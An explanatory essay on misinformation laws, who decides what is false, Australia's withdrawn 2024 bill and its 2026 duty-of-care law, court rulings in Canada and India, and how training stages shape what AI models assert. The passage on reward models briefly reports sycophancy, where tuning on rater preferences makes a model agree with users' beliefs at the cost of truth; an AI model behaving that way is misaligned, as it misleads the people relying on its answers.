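# Laws against misinformation, why they fail, and whose standard of truth AI should apply

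## What misinformation laws do, and how AI systems come to judge truth

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation spread with intent to deceive. Since the mid-2010s, many governments have passed laws against one or both, and social media platforms have built large operations to find and suppress them. AI models now answer factual questions directly, so the companies behind them face a similar problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as false.

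"Misinformation" and "disinformation" have no universally accepted definitions, according to *Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2024* (Fraser and Murphy, 2024), a briefing for the Australian parliament. *Lawful but Awful* (Chesterman, 2025) uses "misinformation" for falsehood without malice and "disinformation" for deceptive falsehood, and adds "mal-information" for true material used to injure someone, such as intimate photographs published without consent. Australia's misinformation bill of 2024, which the government later withdrew, also counted falsehoods as disinformation when they spread through inauthentic behaviour, such as a network of automated accounts posing as people. The definition matters because a law that ignores intent also catches people who pass on a rumour in good faith.

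### Older laws and newer ones

Legal systems have long punished certain lies. Fraud law covers deceiving people out of money or property, defamation law covers statements that damage an identifiable person's reputation, and perjury is lying under oath. None of these laws punishes a statement only because it is false, and courts applying them hear evidence about specific statements by a specific speaker.

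These laws also apply to AI. *Addressing Misinformation and Disinformation* (Meese and Tan, 2026) describes how the activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta for defamation after its chatbot falsely stated that he had taken part in the January 2021 Capitol riot, and Meta settled. In 2024 the US telecommunications regulator fined a political consultant $6 million over calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people not to vote in a primary.

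A misinformation law, by contrast, attaches duties or penalties to content because it is false or misleading, even if no buyer was defrauded and no individual defamed. Its usual target is what Chesterman calls "lawful but awful" speech. The media-law blog Inforrm (2019) identified the resulting difficulty in a British government proposal of that year: a post can deliberately deceive people with false claims and still be lawful. A moderator who has to act on it has no existing offence to measure it against. Legislators can add a harm test, but a broad list of harms leaves the law broad. The Parliament of Singapore's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Bill* (2019) listed threats to national security and public health, but also anything likely to "diminish public confidence" in the government's performance of its duties.

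Chesterman counted 151 national laws on online falsehood by the end of 2023, up from 45 in 2016, and found that 102 of the 193 UN member states had at least one. Not all of them are strictly misinformation laws. One, a 1996 American statute, does nearly the opposite by shielding platforms from liability for what their users post. The Center for International Media Assistance (CIMA) found that 78 countries passed misinformation laws between 2011 and 2022. It distinguishes laws that promote transparency or media literacy from the many that make it a crime to create or spread "fake news".

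The laws in Chesterman's collection most often provide for fines and prison terms, and more of them provide for removing content than for correcting it. Chesterman also scored each country's laws from 0 to 20 for breadth and severity. China, Kyrgyzstan, Singapore, Syria, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates scored 20, and less free countries generally scored higher. The scores measure the text of the laws, not their enforcement, so a country with a harsh law that nobody applies would still rank near the top. Democracies adopted such laws later but are catching up. In the United Nations' "Western Europe and Others" group, the number of countries with a misinformation law rose from two in 2016 to 14 in 2023.

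### Who decides that a statement is false

An arbiter of truth is a person, body or system whose ruling on whether a claim is true has consequences for others. Lawmakers have given that job to ministers, courts, regulators and government fact-checkers, and platforms do it where lawmakers have given it to nobody.

Singapore's 2019 bill lets any minister order a correction if somebody has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and the minister thinks a correction is in the public interest. A statement counts as false if it is misleading even in part. The recipient of the order must publish a notice that the statement is false, even if they had no reason to doubt it. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information, MDDI (2024), told parliament that the minister responsible for the subject makes the assessment, with help from expert staff. The Ministry of Law's *Issuance of Correction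 Direction under the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation* (2026) describes a recent case, in which the Minister for Law ordered the publisher Terry Xu and a company to post correction notices on the website and social media pages of The Online Citizen, and in a national newspaper. The order concerned an article about the appointment of the Attorney-General, who holds one of the state's most senior legal offices.

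In 2018, France gave judges an urgent procedure for stopping the online spread of inaccurate or misleading claims of fact that could distort a vote, as Revue Politique explains. The law applies only when somebody spreads the claims deliberately, on a massive scale, and by artificial or automated means. The Constitutional Council upheld the law but confined it to information whose falsity is "manifest", according to CREOGN, the research centre of the French gendarmerie's officer school. Judges therefore cannot use the law against a claim that is merely doubtful.

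A regulator can also supervise platforms without ruling on posts one by one. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to civic discourse, and the European Commission checks their work. Australia's bill would have left platforms to identify falsehoods under codes that the media regulator could enforce. But a regulator that penalises a platform for missing falsehoods still needs some view of which posts were false.

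A 2023 scheme by India's central government allowed its own fact-checking unit to label content about the government's business "fake or false or misleading". Platforms that left such content up risked liability for it. Verfassungsblog's *The Bombay High Court Dismisses the Ministry of Truth* (2024) reports on the court ruling against the scheme.

Every large platform also has its own moderation system, made up of the rules, staff and software it uses to remove, label or demote content. That system remains if a misinformation law is repealed or never passed. Meese and Tan cite Michael Davis, a former public servant who helped develop Australia's voluntary industry code, for the view that without wider regulation platforms become "the arbiters of truth".

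### Accuracy and legitimacy

An arbiter can be right and still lack legitimacy, which is the standing to make rulings that people have reason to accept even when they think them wrong. For example, someone who loses a lawsuit may pay the damages while still believing that the judge erred. To assess legitimacy, it helps to ask what standard is applied, who applies it, what procedure they follow, and what appeal is available.

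Singapore's bill answers all four questions clearly, but the answers aren't reassuring. The standard covers partly misleading statements, and a politician serving as minister applies it through an assessment inside the ministry. An appeal goes first to the same minister and only then to the High Court. The court may set the order aside if the statement was true or was not a statement of fact, if the appellant did not communicate it, or if compliance is technically impossible. This is a real check on errors about truth, but it doesn't cover the minister's opinion that a correction serves the public interest. The order normally stays in force during the appeal.

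Platforms do poorly on the same questions for other reasons. A company writes its own standard and can change it overnight. Meese and Tan point out that users may never learn that a company has demoted their posts. Users can't appeal a decision they don't know about. Meese and Tan treat Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's decisions, as a notable exception to the general lack of accountability.

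### Three questions that need different treatment

Much of the argument over arbiters goes wrong because people use "contested" for several different conditions.

A politically contested fact is a factual claim on which opposing political camps disagree, however strong the evidence. One example is the claim that the 2020 US presidential election was stolen. The evidence against it is strong and consistent. Courts heard dozens of challenges and none changed the outcome, and Georgia's hand count of its ballots confirmed Joe Biden's win there. Many of Donald Trump's supporters still believe that fraud decided the election.

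The evidence does not yet establish how many lives lockdowns saved during the COVID-19 pandemic. Any estimate has to compare what happened with what would have happened without lockdowns, which nobody could observe. People also stayed home voluntarily before governments ordered them to, so researchers have to separate the effect of the orders from the effect of fear. Fraser and Murphy recall that experts disagreed about such measures from early in the pandemic and that official advice changed and sometimes reversed. They cite the constitutional scholar Anne Twomey, who warned that a consensus can shift. The question is also politically charged, but even an honest arbiter with no political views would have to give a range of estimates.

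Whether voters should have to show identification is a value question with factual parts, such as how often people vote under another person's name and how many eligible voters lack the required documents. Two people could agree on those figures and still disagree about the law, because one gives more weight to preventing fraudulent votes and the other to not turning lawful voters away. An arbiter of facts could not settle that disagreement.

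An arbiter can fail by misjudging whether the evidence settles a question. It misstates the evidence if it treats the election claim as an open debate, and it claims knowledge that nobody has if it gives one official figure for lives saved by lockdowns.

### Where an AI model's standard of truth comes from

What a language model will assert depends on several stages of its development and use, not on a list of true statements inside it. Different people control those stages.

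Developers first train a model on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts each next fragment of text well. The sentences are not labeled as true or false. Writing about the 2020 election, for example, includes court judgments, news reports and posts alleging fraud, and a model with only this training can continue any of them in the same vein. Its output depends on the preceding words, how common each version was in the training text, and which sources the developer filtered out or used more heavily.

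Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to their choices. In the usual formula, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). This probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as A's lead grows. The developer then tunes the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The formula has no term for truth. If raters favour answers that match their own beliefs, the tuned model will produce more of them. Chesterman mentions this known result, called sycophancy, in which fine-tuning makes a model seem more helpful but less truthful. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace raters with automatic checks, but no such check exists for most political claims.

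Many developers also write a model specification, a statement of how the model should behave, and use it in training or evaluation. Human raters can use it as a guide, or another AI model can grade answers against it. A typical rule might require the model to state well-established facts plainly and to be balanced on matters of value. Someone must still decide which questions count as well-established fact and which as matters of value, and for the election claim that decision determines how the model answers.

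After training, the company that runs a product can add a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's messages. The company can use it to change how the model treats a topic within minutes, without retraining, and users often can't see the prompt.

Finally, many AI products search the web while answering and add the passages they find to the model's input. For recent events, these passages may influence the answer more than anything in training. The standard of truth then depends partly on how the search engine ranks results and on who has published about the subject.

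A user who asks whether the election was stolen sees one reply and usually can't tell which of these stages produced it. Chesterman contrasts this with web search, where a list of results at least reminded people that several answers existed. The question about appeal, one of the four about legitimacy, is especially awkward here because a user can argue with the model, but changing its answer in one conversation doesn't change the underlying standard.

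### How a classifier turns a score into a removal

Moderation software works more simply, using classifiers, which are programs that sort content into categories. Meese and Tan describe how platforms build one for misinformation from a large database of human ratings. The classifier gives each new post a score, say between 0 and 1, and the company sets thresholds for action. The company might delete posts above 0.95, label and demote those above 0.8, and send those above 0.6 to a human reviewer. In Meta's fact-checking programme, the reviewers were outside fact-checkers, who chose which of the posts flagged by software to investigate and rated them with terms such as "false" or "missing context". In the United States, Meta has since replaced the programme with notes written by users.

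The score estimates how likely the raters would have been to call the post false. It reflects their mistakes and their politics, and it can be wrong about a new claim unlike any they rated.

The threshold is a separate choice, and a hard one, because accurate posts so outnumber false ones that even a small error rate produces many mistakes. Suppose a platform carries a million posts, of which 10,000 are false. At a strict threshold, the classifier catches 6,000 of the false posts and wrongly flags 0.2% of the accurate ones, or 1,980, so about a quarter of the posts it flags are accurate. At a looser threshold, it catches 9,000 false posts but wrongly flags 3% of the accurate ones, or 29,700, so more than three-quarters of the posts it flags are accurate.

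How sure a company should be that a post is false before deleting it depends on how much it loses from each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that a post is false, H the company's loss from leaving a false post up, and L its loss from deleting an accurate one. Deletion has the lower expected loss when p is greater than L / (L + H). If L is 4 and H is 1, the company deletes a post only when p is above 0.8. A law that fines platforms for leaving up false posts, but not for deleting accurate ones, raises H without changing L. If H rises to 4, the threshold drops to 0.5, and the company will delete posts that it thinks have a 45% chance of being accurate. Lawyers use the term over-removal when a platform deletes lawful content to avoid a penalty.

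## Australia's misinformation bill, its withdrawal and the law that followed

In 2019 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission completed an inquiry into digital platforms and warned about false information spreading on them. The conservative Coalition government asked the industry to write its own rules rather than legislating. In February 2021 the Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI), the trade body for platforms such as Google and Meta, introduced a voluntary code on misinformation and disinformation.

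The media regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), reviewed the code that June. Fraser and Murphy record that ACMA credited the companies with taking some action but found numerous flaws. ACMA asked for legal power to collect records and Australian data from platforms so it could check whether their measures worked. It also asked for reserve powers to register and enforce industry codes, and to set its own standards if the voluntary code failed. The Coalition government published the review in 2022, welcomed all five of its recommendations and promised legislation that year, but lost the election in May without introducing any.

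The voluntary code had little force. In 2023, during the referendum campaign on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament, X removed the option for users to report political misinformation. The research group Reset.Tech Australia complained, and in November DIGI expelled X from the code. Expulsion was DIGI's strongest sanction, and it had no legal consequences for X.

By then the new Labor government had taken up the promise. Michelle Rowland, the communications minister, published a draft bill in June 2023. It attracted 2,418 public submissions and about 20,000 comments, many of them hostile. Rowland introduced a revised bill on 12 September 2024. The House of Representatives, where Labor had a majority, passed it on 7 November by 78 votes to 57. On 24 November, the day before a Senate committee was due to report, Rowland announced that the government would drop the bill.

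### What the bill counted as misinformation

Under the 2024 bill, content on a digital platform was misinformation if it met four conditions:

1. It contained information that was "reasonably verifiable as false, misleading or deceptive".
2. The service provided it to one or more users in Australia.
3. It was reasonably likely to cause or contribute to serious harm.
4. None of the bill's exclusions applied to the way it was disseminated.

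The words "reasonably verifiable" were new. The 2023 draft had asked only whether the information was false, misleading or deceptive.

"Serious harm" meant one of six things: interference with an election; harm to public health; vilification of a group, or of a person because of certain characteristics; intentional physical injury to an individual; imminent damage to critical infrastructure or disruption of emergency services; and imminent harm to the economy. The harm also had to have "significant and far-reaching consequences" for the community or a segment of it, or severe consequences for an individual.

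The bill excluded parody and satire, professional news, and reasonable dissemination for an academic, artistic, scientific or religious purpose. It also largely exempted private messages, but a message did not count as private if it went to more than 1,000 people. ACMA could change that limit by a rule that parliament could overturn, and Fraser and Murphy point out that the limit could in theory have been as low as two.

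### A vaccine claim under the definition

In September 2021 Australia's official vaccine advisers were recommending COVID-19 vaccination for all children aged 12 to 15. Their British counterparts had just declined to recommend it for healthy children of that age. The British committee thought the health benefits slightly outweighed the known risks, which included rare cases of heart inflammation, but by too little to justify vaccinating them all. Britain's chief medical officers then recommended a single dose, partly to reduce disruption to schooling.

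Suppose the bill had been law that month and an Australian parent had posted that the vaccine does too little for a healthy 13-year-old to justify its risks. The post would have met the second condition, because Australians could see it, and the fourth, because the parent wasn't joking, reporting news or doing research. But a newspaper could have printed the same sentence under the exclusion for professional news, and a paediatrician discussing the British decision could probably have relied on the scientific exclusion.

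The third condition required a prediction about a post's effects. The bill's definition of public health harm included harm to "the efficacy of preventative health measures", and the explanatory memorandum, the government's guide to the bill, mentioned false claims about the safety and effectiveness of vaccines. One parent's post would hardly have far-reaching consequences by itself, but it only had to be likely to "contribute to" serious harm. A platform could therefore reasonably treat it as one of thousands of similar posts that together lowered vaccination rates.

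The remaining condition, the first, requires someone to choose between experts. The memorandum listed expert opinion or advice among the matters to consider in deciding whether information was verifiably false. The post contradicts the Australian advisers' recommendation, but a reviewer who consults the British committee will find it defensible, since that committee also judged the benefit too small for a general programme. The definition included no rule for choosing between them. Preferring the Australian advice because it is Australian might be a sensible policy, but it wouldn't verify that the post is false. "Justify" is also partly a value judgement about how much risk a parent should accept for a small benefit, and no expert body can verify that.

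The platform's staff or software would make this choice first. ACMA might have to make it again when judging whether the platform was doing enough about misinformation, and a court would make the final decision if ACMA sought a penalty.

The answer can also change. By 2025 Australia's advisers no longer recommended the vaccine for healthy children. Most children had some immunity by then, so the change doesn't show that the parent was right in 2021. But a classifier trained on rulings from 2021 would have kept flagging a claim that now matched official advice.

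A reviewer could have applied the first condition to other vaccine claims without choosing sides. No expert body thinks that COVID-19 vaccines contain microchips, for example. The definition worked when experts agreed, but early in an epidemic they often disagree about the advice that matters most, and the definition gave little guidance in those cases.

### Codes, standards and fines

The bill's duties fell mainly on platforms, and it did not require the parent to be accurate. Sections of the industry would have had the first chance to write the detailed rules, by drafting misinformation codes and submitting them to ACMA. Once ACMA registered a code, compliance would have been compulsory. ACMA could also have imposed its own standard in certain circumstances, for example if a code had failed or no industry body existed to write one.

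ACMA could register a code or set a standard only if satisfied that it was suited to protecting the community from serious harm and went "no further than reasonably necessary". Australia's constitution contains no general right to free speech, but the High Court has found that it implies a freedom of political communication. A law that burdens political speech more than it needs to is therefore invalid, and the test was meant to keep codes and standards within that limit.

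A company that breached a code would have faced a maximum penalty of 2% of its annual turnover or 10,000 penalty units, whichever was greater. For breaching a standard, the maximum was 5% of turnover or 25,000 units, again whichever was greater. A penalty unit is a fixed sum used in Australian law, worth A$313 when Rowland introduced the bill. For a company with a turnover of A$10 billion, the maximum would have been A$200 million for breaching a code and A$500 million for breaching a standard.

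Under the bill, a code or standard could require a platform to delete content or ban a user only for disinformation that involved inauthentic behaviour. The parent in the example had posted sincerely from a real account, so no code could have required the platform to delete the post. A code could have required other measures, such as a warning label or a lower ranking in people's feeds.

A platform could still delete the post voluntarily, and because the fines applied only to doing too little, they encouraged over-removal. The main safeguard against this was a set of complaint and dispute procedures that let users challenge a platform's decisions. These might have restored some posts, but only if the users who wrote them noticed the removal and complained.

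### The objections and the government's replies

Much of the best-known criticism concerned the 2023 draft, and the government changed parts of the text in response. Anne Twomey had objected that experts disagree and that a consensus can change. The government addressed this by requiring that falsity be "reasonably verifiable" and by listing matters to consider in the memorandum. This helps with claims that nobody could check, but not with the vaccine post. Fraser and Murphy raised Twomey's objection again in response to the 2024 text.

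The Australian Human Rights Commission, an independent statutory body, noted that the draft never defined "information", so it might cover opinion and commentary as well as fact. The Commission also thought the harm test, which was meant to exclude such material, was weak because content needed only to be "reasonably likely" to "contribute to" harm. It questioned whether ACMA could enforce the scheme without ruling on individual posts. The government replied that the bill dealt with systems and processes and that platforms would identify misinformation themselves. That describes the procedure accurately, but ACMA still could not have penalised a platform for missing falsehoods without deciding for itself which posts were false.

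The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, was more concerned about officials' discretion. An official deciding whether content was likely to cause serious harm had to consider factors such as its author and purpose, but had no express duty to consider freedom of expression. The government could point to the "reasonably necessary" limit on codes and standards. But the 2024 bill kept much the same list of factors and gave the minister a new power to add to it.

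The government narrowed the category of economic harm. The 2023 draft had covered financial harm to individual Australians, while the 2024 bill covered only imminent harm to the economy. The Human Rights Commission still wanted the category removed, because a post criticising a company's environmental record might affect the markets. The Victorian Bar complained that nobody had to lose money for the harm to count.

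The Law Council also relayed a concern that large fines would make platforms too cautious and lead them to censor lawful posts. In its guidance, the government described the fines as a deterrent to systemic failure, proportionate to the damage misinformation could do. That explains the high maximums, but it doesn't show that platforms would delete only false posts. David Coleman, the Coalition's communications spokesman, also argued that platforms would remove too much, and added that the bill appeared to cover opinions. The government answered that the bill kept strong protections for free speech, and that the Coalition had itself promised to legislate when in office.

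DIGI accepted a formal role for ACMA in overseeing its code but wanted tighter definitions, because its members would have to apply them to millions of posts. The bill met that concern only partly, since it let the industry draft the codes but fixed the definition in statute.

Other critics thought the bill was too lenient on powerful companies. The Greens objected that it exempted media owners such as Rupert Murdoch while leaving technology billionaires such as Elon Musk to decide what was true. The government defended the news exemption by arguing that publishers already follow editorial standards. It said platforms already make decisions about what is true, and the bill would make them do so openly. David Pocock, an independent senator, agreed that misinformation was a serious problem but thought this bill was the wrong way to address it. The government responded to senators with his view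 mainly by citing refinements it had already agreed with independents and minor parties in the House. Reset.Tech wanted ACMA to be able to bypass industry codes and set a standard immediately.

These demands were hard to reconcile. A stronger role for ACMA would have met Reset.Tech's demands and perhaps the Greens', but it would have strengthened the Law Council's objection. Narrower definitions would have suited DIGI and the Human Rights Commission, but they would have left more decisions about harmful falsehoods to the companies the Greens distrusted.

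### Why the bill failed

In its withdrawal statement, the Australian Government (2024) said there was "no pathway" through the Senate and accused the Coalition of partisanship. The charge has some basis, because the Coalition had commissioned the voluntary code, welcomed ACMA's recommendations and promised a law, and the powers in Labor's bill closely followed those recommendations. But ACMA's proposals for new powers had not settled how a statute should define misinformation, and the Coalition never published its own bill, so it could consistently support the powers while rejecting Labor's definition.

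The other explanation is that the bill lacked legitimacy, because too few people would have accepted rulings made under it. Partisanship can't explain the objections of the Human Rights Commission or the Law Council. Two parliamentary committees that examine bills for their effect on rights also raised concerns. The government said 80% of Australians wanted action, but people can want action against falsehoods without accepting a particular judge of them. The thousands of hostile submissions are weak evidence that the bill lacked legitimacy, since people who dislike a proposal are more likely to write in.

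Partisanship made the bill vulnerable, but it failed because its design could not win over the senators whose votes Labor still needed. A bill needs 39 votes if all 76 senators take part. Labor had 25 senators, the Coalition 30, the Greens 11, and small parties and independents the other ten. Coalition support alone would have been enough. Without it, Labor needed the Greens and at least three of the other ten. The Coalition's refusal, which may well have been partisan, therefore left the decision to senators who had little to gain from a Labor defeat. The Greens and Pocock opposed the bill on its merits, and the Greens' main complaint was about who would decide what was true.

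The withdrawal statement listed other measures the government would pursue, including offences for sexually explicit deepfakes, regulation of AI, and a law on truth in election advertising, which South Australia already has. It did not mention the proposal that later became law, although Rowland had announced it earlier that month.

### The Digital Duty of Care

That proposal was a duty of care, a legal duty on a service to reduce foreseeable harm to its users. An independent review of Australia's Online Safety Act had recommended it. According to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), the review concluded that the existing framework had not kept up with changes online. The government published a draft in September 2026, and parliament passed an amended version on 25 November.

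The main difference from the 2024 bill is what triggers the duty. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), the September draft, required services to protect people from "seriously harmful material and conduct". Its list of such harms included child sexual abuse material, threats of violence, and material that encourages suicide, terrorism, illicit drug use or crime. A second list, for children only, included pornography, encouragement of disordered eating, bullying, and material promoting hostility towards women or gender equality. Neither list included anything because it was false. Deciding whether a post encourages suicide may be difficult, but a moderator doesn't need to know whether the post is true.

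Under the draft, a company had to provide a safe environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". It had to weigh the likelihood and severity of a harm against the available ways of reducing it, including their cost and effect on privacy. The listed factors did not include freedom of expression, though the list was not exhaustive. The company also had to assess its risks in writing at least once a year, and before any change that might introduce new ones, and then take effective measures. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, could issue warnings and order specific changes, and a company that failed in its duty was liable to a civil penalty.

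The duty extends to AI. The draft covered services that let users generate material with AI and share it through other online services. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports the government as saying that the law as passed sets minimum standards for AI chatbots. The Australian Government's *Press conference, Canberra* justifies including them by citing girls who get advice from chatbots on living on 600 calories a day. Under the draft's lists, a provider risks a penalty if its chatbot coaches a child in disordered eating, but not if it tells an adult the wrong winner of an election, unless that answer also falls under one of the listed harms.

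The draft had allowed the minister to add to both lists. The Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), published that May, had said that, as safeguards, parliament could disallow ministerial rules and each rule would need a statement on human rights. The Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* still objected to giving politicians "sweeping powers over lawful speech", and to the minister's powers in particular. AAP's *Social media bill revamp snatches minister’s powers* (2026) reported on 15 October that Anika Wells, by then the communications minister, had dropped the power to define new harms after concerns about political censorship. Only parliament would be able to extend the lists.

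The bill also gained a category of excluded material that platforms have no obligation to suppress. According to The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026), published a week before the law passed, the category covered material connected with court proceedings, public health or harm reduction, journalism, entertainment and academic research. Religious material came up in the same debate, according to the contents of a report from the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's inquiry, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026).

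### Whether the new law reaches misinformation

Commentators disagreed about the reach of the September draft because it contained two different scopes. The duty covered the listed harms, but the risk assessment had to cover "all reasonably foreseeable risks", including those relevant to the duty. The word "including" implies that there are others. The law firm Mallesons, in *Digital duty of care*, asked which further risks a company had to assess and address. Since a company also had to take effective measures in response to its assessment, a regulator could argue that a platform which foresaw a wave of election falsehoods had to act against them.

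The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) acknowledged that the duty could conceivably extend to any type of risk but doubted that it would in practice. It relied on the draft's narrow framing of a "safe online environment" as protection from harmful content and conduct. It found little to suggest that the duty would cover risks to democracy or electoral integrity, which are central to the European Union's Digital Services Act. This is the more natural reading, because a misinformation bill had failed two years earlier and a government that wanted to revive it would be very unlikely to do so through one word in a clause on risk assessments.

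The bill's list for children ended with a general item covering any other material that may cause them serious harm, and The Point noted that this item was still there after the minister lost the power to add to the list. The vaccine post matches nothing on the September list for adults, but someone might argue that it causes children serious harm by discouraging vaccination. The post harms a 13-year-old only if the vaccine would have done that child more good than harm, which is what the experts disagreed about in 2021. For health advice, a test of harm can bring back the question of truth that the law was designed to avoid. The exclusion for public health material might protect the post, depending on how the regulator and the courts read it.

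### The renewed charge of censorship

Critics still alleged censorship after the test of falsity was removed. Wells had insisted that the duty was "not about controlling adults online". Angus Taylor, the leader of the opposition, called the bill "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if the Liberal Party wins the 2028 election. The US ambassador, David Brat, said that vaguely defined harms and large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech.

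Brat makes the same argument about over-removal that the Law Council and the Coalition made against the earlier bill, and it applies whether or not a law tests for truth. The incentive to delete lawful posts also grew late in the process. ABC News reports that the government had proposed a maximum penalty of A$109 million (about US$72 million) and that the Greens had it raised to 5% of a company's global revenue. For a company with revenue of US$100 billion, the maximum is now US$5 billion.

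The listed harms still give platforms a better guide than the 2024 definition did. An explicit death threat is easier to recognise than a verifiably false claim about public health. But some of the listed harms are nearly as open to dispute as questions of truth. People who disagree about feminism will disagree about which posts promote hostility towards gender equality, and a cautious platform might restrict ordinary political argument on the subject for users under 18.

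The Coalition opposed both the misinformation bill and the duty of care. It opposed the second even after the government had removed the ministerial power that the Coalition had singled out, which suggests that better drafting alone would not have won its support in 2024. The Greens had rejected the misinformation bill, but they negotiated amendments to the duty of care and voted for it. The duty of care passed the Senate by 36 votes to 23 and the House by 97 to 43. The Senate had changed as well as the design of the legislation. After the 2025 election Labor and the Greens together held a majority there, whereas in 2024 the Greens' support would still have left Labor three votes short.

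Reuters' *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026) reports that the law will take effect in a year and replace a patchwork of online codes of conduct. The September draft repealed codes made under the Online Safety Act. DIGI's misinformation code was never one of these because it has no basis in statute, so companies still choose which duties to accept on falsehood as such. The new duty will have applied for only a few months when Australians vote in 2028, leaving little time to learn whether platforms respond by deleting lawful posts.

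## Misinformation laws in other countries: struck down, abandoned or still in force

Australia's government withdrew its bill before the Senate could vote, so no court ruled on it. Courts elsewhere have ruled on several misinformation laws, and a few governments have had years to apply theirs. The table compares fourteen measures from nine countries and the European Union. Some never used falsity as their main test, but the table includes them because they replaced, or stood in for, a measure that did.

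| Measure | Who decides | Standard | Appeal | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: false-news offence | Criminal courts | Statement the speaker knows is false, likely to injure "a public interest" | Criminal appeals | Supreme Court struck it down in 1992 |
| India: fact-check rule, 2023 | The central government's own unit | "Fake or false or misleading" content about the government's business | No hearing before the unit | High Court struck it down in 2024; government has appealed |
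| California: AB 2839 | Courts, in suits that any recipient can bring | Altered audio or video that seems authentic and may hurt a candidate or confidence in a result | Civil appeals | State cannot enforce it against the plaintiffs |
| California: AB 2655 | Large platforms | Similar to AB 2839 | Courts | Blocked; state has appealed |
| Malaysia: Anti-Fake News Act, 2018 | Criminal courts | News that is "wholly or partly false" | Criminal appeals, but no challenge to some removal orders | Parliament repealed it |
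| US: Disinformation Governance Board | Nobody; the board only advised | None | None | Government closed it in 2022 |
| UK: duties on lawful but harmful content | Platforms, under a regulator | Listed harms, including demonstrably false health advice | Complaint to the platform | Government dropped them in 2022 |
| UK: false communications offence | Criminal courts | Message the sender knows is false and means to cause harm | Criminal appeals | In force since January 2024 |
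| Brazil: "fake news" bill | Platforms and courts | Mainly listed crimes, plus known falsehoods spread by automated accounts | Platform, then courts | Stalled since 2023 |
| Brazil: platform liability ruling | Platforms first, then courts | Illegality | Courts | In force since 2025 |
| Singapore: POFMA | Ministers | False or misleading, even in part | Minister, then High Court | In force since 2019 |
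| Turkey: Article 217/A | Criminal courts | Untrue information on security, public order or health, spread to cause fear | Criminal appeals | In force since 2022 |
| South Korea: Network Act amendment | Courts for damages, large platforms for removals | "False or manipulated information" | Courts | In force since July 2026 |
| EU: Digital Services Act and disinformation code | Platforms, under the European Commission | No test of falsity for individual posts | Platform, dispute body, courts | In force |

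### Laws that courts struck down

Canada's Criminal Code punished anyone who wilfully published a statement they knew to be false if it was likely to cause "injury or mischief to a public interest". Juries twice convicted Ernst Zundel for publishing a pamphlet that presented the Holocaust as a myth spread by a Jewish conspiracy. In *R. v. Zundel* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the offence as unconstitutional by four votes to three.

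The majority reasoned that even deliberate falsehoods count as expression, partly because it is hard to prove that a statement is wholly false. The state could therefore punish them only for a specific and pressing purpose. The offence descended from a law against slandering the nobility, and the majority refused to let the government give it a modern purpose, such as fighting racism, that Parliament never wrote into it. The phrase "public interest" could also cover almost any controversial claim, so the threat of prison might silence minorities.

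The three dissenting judges replied that courts decide whether statements are true every day, and that historical documents can prove a claim about history false. They were surely right about that, and Zundel's pamphlet was an easy case. Their answer on harm was weaker. They wanted to limit "public interest" to the fundamental rights in Canada's Charter, but Parliament had not written that limit into the law, and a speaker in 1985 could not have known that judges would add it.

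A 2023 rule in India provided for a fact-check unit that would label false claims about the central government's business. The comedian Kunal Kamra and several media associations challenged the rule, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union's appeal on IT Rules 2023*. Two judges in Bombay split on the case in January 2024. The government designated its unit on 20 March anyway, and India's Supreme Court suspended it the next day, according to JURIST's *India Supreme Court halts government fact-checking unit amid free speech concerns* (2024). In September, a third judge, A.S. Chandurkar, broke the tie by ruling against the rule.

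In *Kunal Kamra vs Union of India* (2024), the Bombay High Court reasoned that India's constitution lists the grounds on which the state may restrict speech, such as public order, defamation and incitement, and that falsity is not one of them. Justice Gautam Patel, who had voted against the rule in January, held that citizens have a right to speak but no "right to the truth" that would entitle the government to filter their information. He also objected that the government would be judging claims about itself.

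The rule's wording added to the problem. According to Verdictum, Chandurkar noted that the rule gave the unit no guidance on how to identify false information. He also noted that the rule said "fake", "false" or "misleading", so content had to meet only one of those descriptions. An older part of the same rule covered only people who spread misinformation "knowingly and intentionally". The Bombay High Court held in its final order that this condition did not apply to content about the government, so the rule would also have covered people who repeated an error in good faith.

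Justice Neela Gokhale, who had voted to uphold the rule, thought the challenge premature because it rested on fears of misuse. The rule only allowed the unit to identify false content, and a platform that ignored a label would not automatically lose its legal protection. Nobody had yet seen the rule in operation, but platforms had little reason to risk their protection by defending a stranger's post, and Patel expected them to delete content even when they doubted that it was unlawful.

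Patel also found a procedural fault, which was that the unit was not required to give a hearing or reasons. Gokhale gave no opinion on this, and the court's rules allowed the third judge to decide only the points on which the first two had disagreed. The finding therefore has only one judge's authority, although this fault may be the most important one for legitimacy.

The Supreme Court agreed in March 2026 to hear the government's appeal but refused to suspend the judgment in the meantime. Chief Justice Surya Kant called online misinformation dangerous and said any regulation would need clear safeguards. The government also has a separate power to order takedowns of unlawful content, and in July the Supreme Court of India (2026) halted High Court challenges to it. The government wants the Supreme Court to decide those cases together with the fact-check appeal, according to The Tech Trace's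 *SC stays challenges to Section 79(3)(b) content takedown regime*.

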